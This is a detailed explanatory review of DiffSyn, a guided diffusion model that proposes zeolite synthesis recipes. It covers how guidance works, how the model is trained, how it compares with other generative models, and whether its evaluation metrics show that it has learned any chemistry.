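At w = 1, the guided prediction is twice the prediction with the target, minus the prediction without it. The next table shows the calculation at step 250 for a two-number recipe, using invented values for the two predictions and the random draws (0.5 and −1.0).

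| | Temperature | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy value at step 250 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicted noise with the target | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Predicted noise without the target | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Guided prediction | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Mean of the next value | 0.6005 | 0.3991 |
| Fresh noise | +0.0356 | −0.0711 |
| Noisy value at step 249 | 0.636 | 0.328 |

Each prediction implies a clean recipe. Without the target, the network estimates a temperature of 0.50 and a time of 0.50. With the target, it estimates 0.60 and 0.40, so this zeolite needs a hotter and shorter synthesis than average. The guided prediction implies 0.70 and 0.30, which is twice as far from the average in the same direction.

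If guidance pushes a number above 1, the software that reverses the quantile transformation returns the highest value in the data. DiffSyn therefore can't suggest a temperature above the highest one it was fitted to, even if a higher one would work.

### Fit against variety

Stronger guidance makes the recipes more specific to the target but less varied, so a chemist may miss a good alternative. Weaker guidance produces more varied recipes, but some would suit many other zeolites just as well. Pan and colleagues found the best balance at a guidance strength of w = 1.

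Guidance also changes how often DiffSyn suggests each kind of recipe. Suppose a zeolite has two kinds of published recipe, A and B, which are equally common for that zeolite, but A is twice as common as B among all zeolite recipes. At w = 1, the new distribution is proportional to p(x|c)² / p(x), so an ideal guided model would suggest B twice as often as A. How often DiffSyn suggests each kind of recipe is therefore only a rough guide to how common it is in the literature for that zeolite.

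If the network had learned the published recipes for each target perfectly, w = 0 would reproduce them and any guidance would make the match worse. Pan and colleagues preferred w = 1, which suggests that the unguided recipes were too generic. That is understandable for combinations of zeolite and template that the model hadn't trained on. By this kind of measure, image generation seems to require less guidance. In Ho and Salimans's tests, the best FID came at a strength of 0.1 or 0.3, depending on image size. At w = 1 on the smaller images, FID was 12.6, worse than the 1.8 without guidance.

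The other setting is the dropout probability, the share of training cases in which the target is blank. According to *DiffSyn*, a higher value, like a higher w, ties the recipes more closely to the target and reduces their variety. This is doubtful, because the dropout probability doesn't appear in equation 7 and can only affect the result through what the network learns.

Ho and Salimans's results also suggest the opposite. At w = 1, raising the dropout probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can easily recognize the images, from 170 to 131. The FID improved from 12.6 to 9.1. Weaker guidance has the same two effects, so more dropout seems to have made the images follow the target less closely. Recipes may behave differently from images, but Pan and colleagues give no reason to expect this.

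Their dropout probability of 0.1 still looks sound. Ho and Salimans found that 0.1 and 0.2 worked about equally well and that 0.5 was worse overall. *Electronic Structure Guided Inverse Design Using Generative Models* (2025), which applies the same technique to designing materials, uses 0.2 with a guidance strength of 1. Dropout may not even be necessary. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) describes a form of guidance that needs no special training and reports that it matches the standard method.

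### Training the model

The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, a design researchers first developed for medical images. Its layers get narrower and then wider again, with shortcuts that carry information directly from the first half to the second. DiffSyn's U-Net takes in only the twelve numbers of a recipe, along with the step number and the chemical guidance, whereas an image model might take in many thousands of pixel values.

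Training therefore takes little computing power. According to the supplement to *DiffSyn*, it took 51 hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A5000, a graphics card for workstations. The model processed 32 recipes at a time. The supplement lists a million epochs, which probably means a million updates, at about five a second. An epoch normally means one pass through all the training data, and a million passes in 51 hours would require more than 2,000 updates a second. If there were a million updates, the model went through each recipe about 2,000 times, usually with different noise.

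The guidance setting w is much faster to tune than the dropout probability. A researcher can change w whenever the model generates recipes, without retraining it. Each new dropout probability requires another training run, which could take two days on the same card. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning may be difficult for groups with little computing power. They have released their code, so others can at least start from the settings they found.

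### Why diffusion?

Several other kinds of generative model can also propose many recipes for one material. Pan and colleagues expected diffusion to do better than three of them because of how each one works.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into recipes, and the discriminator classifies recipes as generated or published. Training pushes the generator to produce recipes that the discriminator mistakes for published ones, but nothing directly requires those recipes to be varied. If one kind of recipe is convincing enough, the generator may produce it every time, a failure called mode collapse. A diffusion model is less prone to this because it is trained to remove noise from every published recipe and is penalized for errors on the unusual ones too.

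A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to compress a recipe into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. To generate a new recipe, it draws those numbers at random and decodes them in a single pass. Pan and colleagues argue that using a single pass limits how complicated a distribution the model can produce.

A normalizing flow also starts from random noise, but passes it through a chain of reversible transformations. Reversibility lets the model calculate exactly how probable any recipe is, but it also requires each transformation to be simple. In the type that Pan and colleagues tested, each transformation only rescales and shifts some of the numbers, by amounts that depend on the others.

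VAEs and flows have a related problem with materials that have two separate kinds of recipe. Both stretch one continuous cloud of random points into the shape of the data. Pulling the cloud into two clusters tends to leave a trail of points between them that represent recipes no one has used. A diffusion model can separate the clusters more cleanly because it does so gradually, over a thousand steps.

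These arguments are reasonable, but the GAN and VAE that Pan and colleagues built may also have been at a disadvantage. Each starts from only two random numbers, whereas DiffSyn starts from twelve and adds fresh noise at nearly every step. For a given target, a GAN with two random inputs can vary its recipes in only two independent ways, however well it is trained. The same is true of the VAE unless its decoder adds randomness. Some of DiffSyn's advantage could therefore come from the choice to give the other models only two random numbers, rather than from diffusion itself.

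### The cost in speed

DiffSyn takes a thousand steps to produce a recipe, and guidance requires two predictions at each step, one with the target and one without. That makes 2,000 passes through the network per recipe, compared with one for a GAN or a VAE. However, a graphics card can work on many recipes at once, and Pan told Winn that the model can generate 1,000 recipes in under a minute.

For a chemist interested in one zeolite, a minute is negligible compared with the time synthesis takes, as Pan and colleagues point out. Speed would matter more in a search through every combination of framework and template. ZeoSyn's 233 frameworks and 921 templates make about 215,000 pairs, which would take one machine about five months at a minute each.

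There are ways to speed this up. Pan and colleagues mention denoising diffusion implicit models, which can trade some quality for speed, and flow matching, a related type of model that may balance the two better. Taking fewer steps might also work. In one of Ho and Salimans's image tests, 256 steps gave the same FID, a measure of image quality, as 1,024 steps, and a recipe has far fewer numbers than an image.

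## How accurate are the proposed recipes?

Pan and colleagues used DiffSyn to generate 1,000 recipes for each of the 464 pairs of zeolite and template they had kept out of training. They compared each batch with the recipes chemists had published for that pair, and did the same for seven other methods. DiffSyn's recipes were the closest overall to the published ones, but their batch averages differed from the published averages by more than an expert would tolerate for eleven of the twelve numbers in a recipe.

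Few published recipes are available for comparison. ZeoSyn has about ten per system on average, or closer to eight without the failed runs, so a typical batch of 1,000 proposed recipes can be compared with perhaps ten real ones. Some systems will have many more, and some only one.

### Measuring a match

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn the generated recipes into the published ones, where work means the share of recipes that have to move times how far they move. It is zero when the two sets match perfectly. Suppose again that half the published recipes for a zeolite heat the gel at 100 °C and half at 180 °C, and that we compare only temperature. If a model proposes 100 °C in 90% of its recipes and 180 °C in the other 10%, then 40% of its recipes have to move up by 80 °C, so the distance is 0.4 × 80 = 32 °C.

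Pan and colleagues considered a common alternative to the Wasserstein distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it can become infinite when two distributions don't overlap. A batch split between 103 and 177 °C could then score as badly as a batch entirely at 300 °C, even though their Wasserstein distances are 3 °C and 160 °C.

Coverage measures how often generated and published recipes match within a set tolerance. An expert in zeolite synthesis chose the tolerance for each of the twelve numbers in a recipe, such as 5 °C for temperature, based on experimental error and practical usefulness. Coverage precision is the share of generated recipes that match a published one, and coverage recall is the share of published recipes that match a generated one. For example, if half the published recipes use 100 °C and half use 180 °C, a model that always proposes 100 °C has a precision of 1, because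 every suggestion matches a published recipe, and a recall of 0.5, because it misses the recipes at 180 °C.

The coverage F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the model that always proposes 100 °C, this gives 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. The supplement to the *DiffSyn* preprint has the formula as 2/recall + 2/precision, which looks like a misprint because a perfect model would score 4 on a scale that should run from 0 to 1.

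The last measure, the error in the average, is the difference between the mean of the generated values and the mean of the published ones. The table shows all of these measures for five invented batches.

| Generated temperatures | Wasserstein distance | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half at 103 °C, half at 177 °C | 3 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 °C |
| 90% at 100 °C, 10% at 180 °C | 32 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 °C |
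| spread evenly from 100 to 180 °C | 20 °C | 0.13 | 1 | 0.22 | 0 °C |
| all at 100 °C | 40 °C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 40 °C |
| all at 140 °C | 40 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 °C |

None of these scores is enough on its own to judge a model. The batch at 140 °C, a temperature no one uses, has no error in its average and has the same Wasserstein distance as the batch at 100 °C, which a chemist could use. Coverage distinguishes these two batches, but it ignores proportions, so the lopsided 90–10 batch gets a perfect score.

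### Distance from the literature

These are the Wasserstein distances that Pan and colleagues report, averaged over the test systems.

| Model | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.68 |
| Gaussian mixture | 1.26 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.71 |
| GAN | 0.65 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.59 |
| VAE | 0.57 |
| DiffSyn | 0.42 |

The Gaussian mixture describes the recipes as a sum of bell curves, and the Bayesian neural network is a regression model that gives a range of answers. DiffSyn's distance is 26% lower than that of the VAE, the next best model. The gap between DiffSyn and the VAE is about as large as the gap between the VAE and the Bayesian network.

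The scores have no units, and Pan and colleagues don't explain how they combined degrees, hours and ratios. If they had scored each number separately on the 0-to-1 scale they used in training, no score could be greater than 1. The random score is 1.68, so each score probably covers all twelve numbers together. The scores are good for ranking the models, but 0.42 can't be converted into an error in degrees.

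It's also hard to say how close 0.42 is to the best possible score, which is above zero. Suppose a zeolite's recipes split evenly between 100 and 180 °C, but chemists have published only ten, and by chance six are at 100 °C. A model that proposed the correct even split would still be 8 °C away from the published recipes. With so few published recipes per system, this effect could be a substantial part of DiffSyn's score. One way to estimate it would be to measure the distance between two random halves of the published recipes, but Pan and colleagues don't report this.

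The random baseline is very weak. It picks any point in the space of possible recipes, so its average crystallization time is off by 7,005 hours, or more than nine months. Any model that had learned that chemists heat gels for days or weeks would beat it easily. A stronger baseline would draw recipes from the training data regardless of the target, or copy the recipes for the same framework with a different template. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear how much of DiffSyn's score comes from tailoring recipes to the target zeolite and how much from reproducing typical zeolite recipes. The charts that show generated values lining up with published ones don't settle this, because they pool all the systems in the test set, and a model that ignored the target could produce a similar picture.

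The ranking omits a regression model that describes each framework by its average minimum distance (AMD), a geometric fingerprint of the crystal. In the team's comparison of average errors, this model did better than the Bayesian network on ten of the twelve numbers. It gives only one answer per zeolite, but a Wasserstein distance can be calculated for a single answer, as with the batch at 100 °C in the example. Regression may therefore be able to do better than the Bayesian network's 0.71.

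### When the framework and the template are both new

DiffSyn's distance rose from 0.42 to 0.45 on the test systems where neither had appeared in training. That is still lower than any other model's score on the full test set, which is easier.

This is encouraging, but the systems in this group are probably unusual. If the team divided the systems at random, a framework with one known template had a 20% chance of being entirely in the test set, while a framework with three had less than a 1% chance. Most of the new frameworks must therefore have only one or two known templates. Their published recipes may come from one or two articles and resemble each other closely, which could make them easier to match in some ways even though the chemistry is less familiar. Pan and colleagues don't say how many systems the group contains, so it's hard to tell whether a difference of 0.03 means much.

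### Coverage of individual ingredients

The coverage results in *DiffSyn* are better for the elements in the framework and for the ions than for crystallization time, which every model predicted poorly. Generative models beat regression mainly on recall, which is almost inevitable because a model that gives the same answer 1,000 times can't cover published recipes that differ from one another. DiffSyn's advantage over the other generative models came mostly from precision. Precision is more informative because a model with 1,000 attempts can get high recall just by scattering its suggestions widely, but that lowers its precision.

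The tolerances for Si/Ge and Si/B look oddly strict. Both are 0.05, thirty times tighter than the 1.5 allowed for Si/Al, so a gel with 10 silicon atoms per germanium atom would not match one with 10.1. With limits that tight, good scores on germanium and boron probably come mostly from zeolites that contain neither, where the model only has to leave them out.

A bigger limitation is that coverage checks each of the twelve numbers separately. In the invented example from the start, the useless combination of ten days at 180 °C would get full marks for both temperature and time. Generated recipes can also score well on each number even if few of them match a published recipe on all twelve. If a generated recipe had an independent 80% chance of being close to a given published recipe on each number, it would be close on all twelve only about 7% of the time. The numbers in real recipes aren't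 independent, so the true figure would differ, but it can't be worked out from coverage scores.

### Errors in the averages

The next table sets DiffSyn's average errors beside those of the best other model and the expert's tolerances.

| Number | DiffSyn | Best other model | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si/Al | 13.8 | 17.8 (flow) | 1.5 |
| Al/P | 0.10 | 0.12 (VAE) | 0.05 |
| Si/Ge | 0.83 | 1.04 (AMD) | 0.05 |
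| Si/B | 5.61 | 1.85 (AMD) | 0.05 |
| Na⁺/T | 0.09 | 0.09 (flow) | 0.05 |
| K⁺/T | 0.04 | 0.04 (AMD, GAN) | 0.05 |
| OH⁻/T | 0.12 | 0.14 (flow) | 0.05 |
| F⁻/T | 0.09 | 0.10 (GAN) | 0.05 |
| H₂O/T | 24.5 | 24.6 (flow, VAE) | 5 |
| SDA/T | 0.40 | 0.46 (flow) | 0.05 |
| Crystallization temperature | 14.3 °C | 15.7 °C (VAE) | 5 °C |
| Crystallization time | 152 hours | 146 hours (VAE) | 12 hours |

Pan and colleagues count DiffSyn as best on ten of the twelve, but at the precision they report, two of those ten are ties, and its lead on water is only 0.1. The result is still good, because the regression models were trained to minimize this kind of error and DiffSyn wasn't.

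Only the potassium error is within the tolerance. The template error of 0.40 per T-atom is about as large as the amount of template used in the two-week synthesis described earlier. The Si/Al error of 13.8 is also large, since most gels have ratios between 5 and 40.

These figures compare the average of a batch of DiffSyn's recipes with the average of the published ones, and a few extreme values can shift an average a long way, so a typical DiffSyn recipe isn't necessarily off by 14 °C or six days. Suppose nine published recipes for a zeolite take 48 hours and one takes six weeks, or 1,008 hours. Their average is 144 hours. A model that proposed 48 hours every time would be off by 96 hours, eight times the tolerance, even though it matched nine of the ten recipes.

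Averaging can also hide errors in individual recipes, as the batch at 140 °C shows. A small error in the average is therefore weak evidence that the individual recipes are good, and a large one doesn't prove they are bad.

DiffSyn was much less accurate than AMD on boron, scoring 5.61 to AMD's 1.85 (lower is better). Pan and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be a side effect of proposing many recipes. If the data record "no boron" as zero, a batch in which one gel in ten has 50 silicon atoms per boron atom and the rest have no boron would average 5, while a model that proposes only one recipe could predict zero. DiffSyn was only slightly less accurate than the VAE on crystallization time.

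Pan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting time to chemists' habit of reporting round numbers, but rounding alone can't produce an average error of about 150 hours. Rounding to the nearest day changes a time by at most 12 hours, and rounding to the nearest week by at most 84. The occasional very long synthesis must account for some of the error. Chemists may also leave a gel in the oven longer than it needs, so a model that proposed a shorter time could count as wrong even though its recipe would have worked.

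### Five zeolites from the test set

Pan and colleagues also looked closely at individual systems, which they chose because they were chemically interesting or useful in industry. These cases illustrate how the model behaves but aren't a random sample of the 464.

AEL, with the template dipropylamine, is the clearest example of a zeolite with two clusters of recipes. The regression models and the GAN found only one of them, and the Gaussian mixture proposed recipes far from either. The flow and the VAE found both clusters but added many recipes unlike anything in the literature. DiffSyn found both with far fewer such recipes. It also matched the published pairings of temperature and time well, which coverage scores can't measure. It missed the two cold, slow outliers mentioned earlier.

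**MWW** has rings of ten T-atoms and large cavities. DiffSyn's suggestions overlap well with the published recipes on hydroxide, potassium, water, template, temperature and time. However, the heating conditions were a fairly narrow target, because the chart covers only 168 to 172 °C and 150 to 185 hours. The model mainly had to propose about a week at about 170 °C, and a week is a very common choice in zeolite synthesis.

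The recipes for **BEC**, which has intersecting channels with wide openings, are more varied. The chart covers temperatures from 160 to 200 °C and times up to 800 hours. DiffSyn closely matched the published temperatures, times, and amounts of germanium and fluoride, but it missed published recipes with 0.15 to 0.25 template molecules per T-atom. Those values are in the lower half of the chart, so a chemist who relied on DiffSyn might use more template, an expensive ingredient, than necessary.

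For MTT, DiffSyn was accurate on most of the recipe numbers but missed the very low and very high Si/Al ratios. A chemist might want those extreme ratios because the amount of aluminium in the gel influences how many charged sites the finished crystal has.

For **ATO**, the problem was that DiffSyn proposed an extra cluster of recipes, at about 200 °C and 170 hours. Only one published recipe is close to it.

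### Published recipes as a yardstick

The extra ATO recipes might fail, or they might work and chemists may never have tried or reported them. The scores don't show which is true, because any recipe far from those in the literature counts as a mistake.

*DiffSyn* acknowledges this problem in its supplement, but says that it lowers recall and that the reported recall figures are therefore lower bounds. By the paper's own definitions, the problem lowers precision instead. Suppose a batch of ten recipes includes eight that are close to published ones, and together those eight cover three of the four recipes in the literature. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.75. If the model then adds ten workable but unpublished recipes, precision drops to 0.4, but recall stays at 0.75 because the same three published recipes still have a match. If chemists later published every recipe that works, the model's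 precision could rise but not fall, while its recall could do either, depending on whether it had already proposed the new ones.

The success rate in the laboratory could also be lower than the precision. For example, suppose a recipe copied a published FAU synthesis but used the Si/Al ratio of LTA, a competing zeolite. It would count as a hit on eleven of its twelve numbers but could still produce LTA.

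A model can also score well by imitating chemists' habits. In the 2019 study of human bias mentioned earlier, Jia and colleagues examined metal oxides that chemists make in hot water with organic templates, much as they make zeolites. According to Chemistry World, models trained on larger datasets that people had selected did worse than models trained on smaller datasets that people hadn't selected. DiffSyn's test can't detect this problem because the training and test recipes come from the same literature. If chemists use 150 °C mostly out of habit, a model that has learned the habit gets credit for it. Sun and David similarly concluded that their own recipe collections taught models how chemists think about synthesis but gave little new guidance on making materials.

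Missing data on failures is a related problem. *Rolling the dice again*, a later commentary on the 2019 study by the same group, warns that a model can't learn to predict failure from reactions that nearly all succeeded. Missing failures also affect scoring. If the test set contains only successful recipes, a suggestion known to fail and one that no one has tried both count as misses.

Laboratory tests can directly measure whether recipes work. In *Guided Synthesis of EMT Zeolites by Machine Learning* (2026), Olanrewaju, Adhikari and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a recipe would make pure EMT, a zeolite that can form at low temperatures without a template. They used data from 174 experiments in their own laboratory, including 48 that produced no EMT and 69 that produced it intergrown with other phases. They then searched thousands of new recipes for promising ones that differed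 from those already tried, and tested the six with the highest predicted chance of success. Five produced pure EMT, compared with about a third of the original experiments. Two of the five used gels with a lower Si/Al ratio than any in the training data.

That comparison somewhat favors DiffSyn, because the original experiments deliberately covered a wide range of conditions. Within the range of Si/Al ratio and sodium hydroxide that included all the pure samples, 57 of 101 experiments had succeeded. At that rate, at least five of six experiments would succeed by chance about 18% of the time. The six new recipes were also similar to one another, all heated at 40 to 42 °C for about three days.

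Olanrewaju and colleagues also tried their model on 16 published EMT recipes, after filling in some details that the original articles had left out. It classified 11 correctly. But all 16 recipes had produced pure EMT, so a model that always predicted pure EMT would have got all 16 right.

Pan and colleagues write that a full validation of DiffSyn would ideally also show that recipes very different from its suggestions fail to make the target zeolite. Without that test, a successful synthesis could mean that the model found the right conditions, or just that the zeolite forms under a wide range of conditions. They leave that experiment for future work.

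## Has the model learned any chemistry?

Pan and colleagues argue in *DiffSyn* that their model does more than imitate, and that it learned the chemistry behind zeolite synthesis from published recipes alone, without having the rules programmed in. As evidence, they point to patterns in its output that chemists already know from theory or experience. But the published recipes follow many of the same patterns, so a model that only copied the recipes well would reproduce them too.

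### Hotter recipes are shorter

A hotter gel usually crystallizes sooner. Chemists describe the effect of temperature on a reaction's speed with the Arrhenius equation:

k = A × e^(−Eₐ / RT)

Here k is the rate constant, which measures how fast the reaction goes, T is the temperature in kelvins and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the barrier the reaction has to get over, and A is another constant for the reaction. If the crystallization time is inversely proportional to k, then A cancels out when we compare two temperatures:

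t₂ / t₁ = e^[(Eₐ / R) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)]

Raising the temperature of the two-week synthesis described earlier from 150 °C (423 K) to 170 °C (443 K) lowers 1/T by 0.000107. Pan and colleagues don't give an activation energy, but if it is 80 kilojoules per mole, Eₐ / R is about 9,622 kelvins and the exponent is −1.03. The synthesis time then falls to 36% of 336 hours, or about 120 hours.

| Temperature | Predicted crystallization time |
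|---|---|
| 130 °C | 1,038 hours (43 days) |
| 150 °C | 336 hours (14 days) |
| 170 °C | 120 hours (5 days) |
| 190 °C | 47 hours (2 days) |

The supplement to *DiffSyn* shows the generated temperatures and times for two test systems, one with the LTA framework and one with CHA. In both, hotter recipes tend to take less time, which Pan and colleagues say aligns well with the Arrhenius equation.

This is a weak test of the equation, because any rule that shortens the time as the temperature rises would pass it. A stricter test would plot the logarithm of the time against 1/T. Under the Arrhenius equation, the points would fall on a straight line, whose slope gives an activation energy that chemists could compare with laboratory measurements. A model could still pass without having learned anything about rates, by memorizing the two recipes for the invented zeolite from the start. Those recipes,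 ten days at 100 °C and one day at 180 °C, fit the equation perfectly with an activation energy of about 40 kilojoules per mole.

The pattern can also arise without heat speeding up any single reaction. In their 2024 paper on the recipe collection, Pan and colleagues found that zeolite-like materials made from aluminium phosphate usually need much hotter and much shorter syntheses than those made from silicon and aluminium. They suspect this is because the aluminium phosphate materials form in acidic gels and the others in alkaline ones. If the recipes for a system include both kinds, the hotter ones will tend to be shorter because they use different chemistry.

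### Denser frameworks, more water and more heat

The next two comparisons involve framework density, the number of T-atoms per cubic nanometre in an idealized, pure-silica version of the framework. FAU, which has large cages, has a density of 13.3, while MTW has 18.2.

*Recent Synthesis Routes to Previously Inaccessible Zeolite Porosity* (Shin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Villaescusa's rule. When one template can produce several zeolites, the less dense ones tend to form in more concentrated gels. The rule came out of work in the late 1990s on gels with fluoride and very little water, typically under 10 units per unit of silica. Luis Villaescusa, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues write that chemists still don't understand the mechanism well enough.

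Pan and colleagues looked for this pattern in DiffSyn's recipes for high-silica zeolites made with fluoride. High-silica here means a Si/Al ratio above 30, presumably in the gel. They compared each framework's density with the median amount of water per T-atom in its generated gels. The rank correlation was 0.673, on a scale where 1 means that both lists put the frameworks in the same order, −1 means that the orders are opposite, and values close to 0 mean that they are unrelated. The chart in the supplement to *DiffSyn* has 17 frameworks, and with that many, a correlation this strong would come up by chance only about three times in a thousand.

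So the pattern is probably real, but it isn't quite Villaescusa's rule, which compares zeolites that form with the same template. The 17 frameworks almost certainly involve many templates. A researcher could use DiffSyn to test the rule as stated, because the template is one of the model's inputs. The test would hold the template fixed, generate recipes for several frameworks that the template can produce, and check whether the denser frameworks get more dilute gels.

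Chemists may also have strengthened the pattern in the literature by following the rule. According to Shin and colleagues, concentrated fluoride gels led to several new zeolites, including ISV, one of the least dense frameworks on the chart. A chemist who wants an open framework therefore has good reason to start with a concentrated gel and may never try a dilute one. The published recipes would then follow the rule more closely than the chemistry requires, and so would a model trained on them.

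The other comparison is with temperature, which Pan and colleagues connect to Ostwald's rule of stages. *An Introduction to Zeolite Synthesis Using Imidazolium-Based Cations as Organic Structure-Directing Agents* traces the rule to 1897, when Ostwald observed that solids first crystallize in a less stable form and later convert to a more stable one. Zeolites follow this rule, and their denser frameworks are generally more stable. Pan and colleagues reason that a hotter gel can more easily overcome the energy barrier to forming these denser frameworks.

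The rank correlation between framework density and the median generated temperature was 0.931 for large-pore zeolites made from silicon and aluminium, whose widest openings are rings of 12 T-atoms. The chart shows eight frameworks, with densities from 13.3 (FAU and EMT) to 18.7 (STO). Part of the correlation may come from FAU and EMT, which tend to form at low temperatures. If those two had the lowest temperatures and the other six were in random order, the correlation would still average about 0.57. The reported figure is much higher, so there must be some order among the other six.

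However, Pan and colleagues had already found this pattern in the published recipes in 2024. Denser frameworks tended to be made at higher temperatures among small-pore and large-pore zeolites, but there was no clear trend among those with medium or extra-large pores. They called it a rule of thumb. DiffSyn's 0.931 is for large-pore zeolites, where the published recipes were already known to follow the pattern. Testing DiffSyn on medium-pore zeolites would be more informative, because it would show whether the model reproduces the exception too or applies the rule where the published recipes don't support it.

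The 2024 paper, however, reports that the typical temperature rises with pore size, and suggests that larger-pore zeolites may need more heat to form because they are *less* stable. Heat may well help in both ways, but if high temperatures can explain both more stable and less stable products, a model's use of high temperatures for one of them is weak evidence that it has learned the reason.

DiffSyn's task was also easier in both comparisons because framework density is one of the measurements it receives about each zeolite. It only had to learn how that measurement relates to the water and temperature in published recipes.

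### What the model learned about structure

Pan and colleagues also examined which frameworks DiffSyn's zeolite encoder represents similarly. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every framework in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced six clusters, which they describe by the number of channels and the largest sphere that can travel through the framework. The frameworks in one cluster, for example, have many channels but narrow passages, while those in another have few channels and wide passages. Three of the six clusters include both high and low values of one of the two properties.

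The DiffSyn paper interprets the clusters as a sign that the encoder has learned to separate structurally distinct materials. As with the earlier plots of the encoder's outputs, though, the inputs already described each material's structure, so clustering the raw measurements might give much the same groups. Comparing the two sets of clusters would show whether training on recipes changed the groupings. It would be stronger evidence of learned chemistry if the encoder had grouped two geometrically different frameworks because chemists make them in similar ways.

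The framework of BEC, one of the test zeolites, contains double four-rings, which are small cubes with a T-atom at each corner. Germanium and fluoride help to stabilize these cubes. Because DiffSyn matched the published amounts of both, Pan and colleagues suggest that it has learned which conditions favour particular building units. It may have, but BEC is one of the large-pore zeolites that chemists often make with germanium. If the training data included recipes for BEC with other templates, the model could have learned to associate BEC with germanium without learning anything about the cubes.

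A check on UFI, the zeolite the team later made in the laboratory, gave a mixed result. The researchers looked for the published recipes closest to DiffSyn's suggestions for UFI, adjusting for how often each framework appears in the literature. The two best matches, PAU and RHO, share a type of cage with UFI. The other matching frameworks have no building units in common with UFI. Pan and colleagues conclude that building units alone can't explain which zeolites have similar recipes.

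### Where two zeolites compete

Pan and colleagues tested whether DiffSyn can tell competing zeolites apart. They used it to generate template-free recipes for FAU and LTA, the pair with similar gels described earlier, and plotted the recipes on a triangular chart by their relative amounts of silicon, aluminium and hydroxide. The generated recipes for the two zeolites fall in different but partly overlapping regions, and the overlap lies where published recipes can give either product. The supplement shows a similar result for another competing pair, ERI and KFI.

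This could help a chemist who wants pure FAU choose a gel well inside the FAU region and away from the overlap. That is harder than matching typical recipes, because DiffSyn learns which recipes make a given zeolite, and the chemist also needs to know which zeolite a given recipe will make. Pan and colleagues see the overlap as evidence that the model captures both relationships.

To tell which zeolite a recipe is for, we also need to know how common published recipes for each zeolite are. Suppose 2% of DiffSyn's FAU recipes and 1% of its LTA recipes fall in the same small patch of the chart. If published recipes for the two zeolites are equally common, a recipe in that patch is twice as likely to be for FAU as for LTA. If LTA recipes are three times as common, the odds of FAU to LTA become two to three, so the chance of FAU drops to 40%. Both figures assume that the recipe makes one of these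 two zeolites, rather than a third product such as GIS or an amorphous solid.

Guidance could make the two regions look more separate than they are in the literature, because it pushes each batch towards recipes that are distinctive for its target. But the chart could exaggerate the overlap, because it shows only three ingredients. Two recipes at the same point might still differ in water, temperature or time, and that difference could decide which zeolite forms.

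Pan and colleagues describe the predicted boundary as accurate but don't give a score for it. One way to score it would be to take published recipes that the model hadn't trained on, use DiffSyn to predict which of the two zeolites each recipe was more likely to make, and count the correct predictions.

### Copying or understanding?

A program with no model of reaction rates or stability could answer every request by picking a random published recipe for the same framework. Its higher-temperature recipes would still take less time wherever the published ones do, and its FAU and LTA recipes would overlap where the published ones do. Its correlations with framework density would also be about the same as in the literature.

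Pan and colleagues don't report those correlations for the published recipes, so DiffSyn's are hard to interpret. If the published figure for temperature were 0.95, DiffSyn's 0.931 would nearly match it. If the published figure were 0.6, DiffSyn would have strengthened the pattern, perhaps by averaging out noise in the data or because guidance exaggerates the differences between zeolites.

Results on unseen systems are better evidence, because the model has no published recipes for that exact combination of framework and template to copy.

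| Result | Zeolites examined | Unseen in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter recipes are shorter | LTA and CHA | yes |
| Denser frameworks get more dilute gels | 17 high-silica frameworks made with fluoride | not stated |
| Denser frameworks get hotter recipes | 8 large-pore frameworks | not stated |
| Frameworks cluster by structure | frameworks in general | not a test on unseen systems |
| Germanium and fluoride for BEC | BEC | yes |
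| Recipes overlap for competing zeolites | FAU and LTA | yes |
| Recipes overlap for competing zeolites | ERI and KFI | not stated |

But DiffSyn very probably trained on recipes for CHA and FAU with other templates, because both are among the most common frameworks in the collection. The best evidence that it can go beyond familiar frameworks is that its recipes were only slightly less accurate when the framework and the template were both new. Pan and colleagues also offer calculations of how strongly sodium and potassium bind to parts of UFI, and these calculations don't depend on published recipes.

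The evidence suggests that DiffSyn has learned how recipes tend to vary with structure and can apply this to new combinations. Experienced chemists have a lot of useful knowledge of this kind. But the evidence doesn't show that the model has learned why the patterns hold, which would matter most for a zeolite unlike any in the training data. Pan and colleagues, from the same group, gave a similar warning in 2024 about the method they used to interpret their classifier, noting that strong correlations in the data could lead to wrong conclusions about which conditions matter.

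To separate the two readings, chemists would need experiments where they predict different results. FAU and LTA would be convenient to start with, since the gels described earlier crystallized at 75 °C in 12 to 48 hours. Chemists could prepare a few dozen gels with unpublished compositions, concentrating on those where DiffSyn predicts one zeolite and the most similar published recipe made the other. If DiffSyn were right much more often than predictions based on the most similar recipe, it would have learned more than which published recipes are similar.

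Tests should also include gels that DiffSyn would almost never propose for FAU or LTA. Pan and colleagues left this kind of test for future work. If many of those gels still produce good samples of either zeolite, the edges of DiffSyn's regions mostly reflect the limits of what chemists have tried.

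## How does a chemist choose among a thousand suggested recipes?

A chemist first has to pick a template, because it is one of DiffSyn's two inputs. The model then generates a batch of recipes, and the chemist ranks them by whatever matters most in practice. Pan and colleagues, for example, ranked recipes for CHA by ingredient price and crystallization time.

### Picking the template

For a well-studied framework, the literature usually offers a template. CHA's usual one is trimethyladamantyl ammonium (TMAda), a compact molecule built around a cage of carbon atoms. For less familiar frameworks, or to find a cheaper molecule, chemists can screen candidates by simulation. The software places the molecule inside the framework's pores, lets the atoms settle into a comfortable position and calculates the binding energy:

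binding energy = E(framework with the molecule inside) − E(empty framework) − E(molecule alone)

A more negative binding energy means the molecule fits better. But a good fit with the target framework isn't enough, because the same molecule may fit a competing framework even better. The table shows invented binding energies for two templates, in kilojoules per mole.

| Template | In CHA | In AEI |
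|---|---|---|
| A | −110 | −115 |
| B | −95 | −70 |

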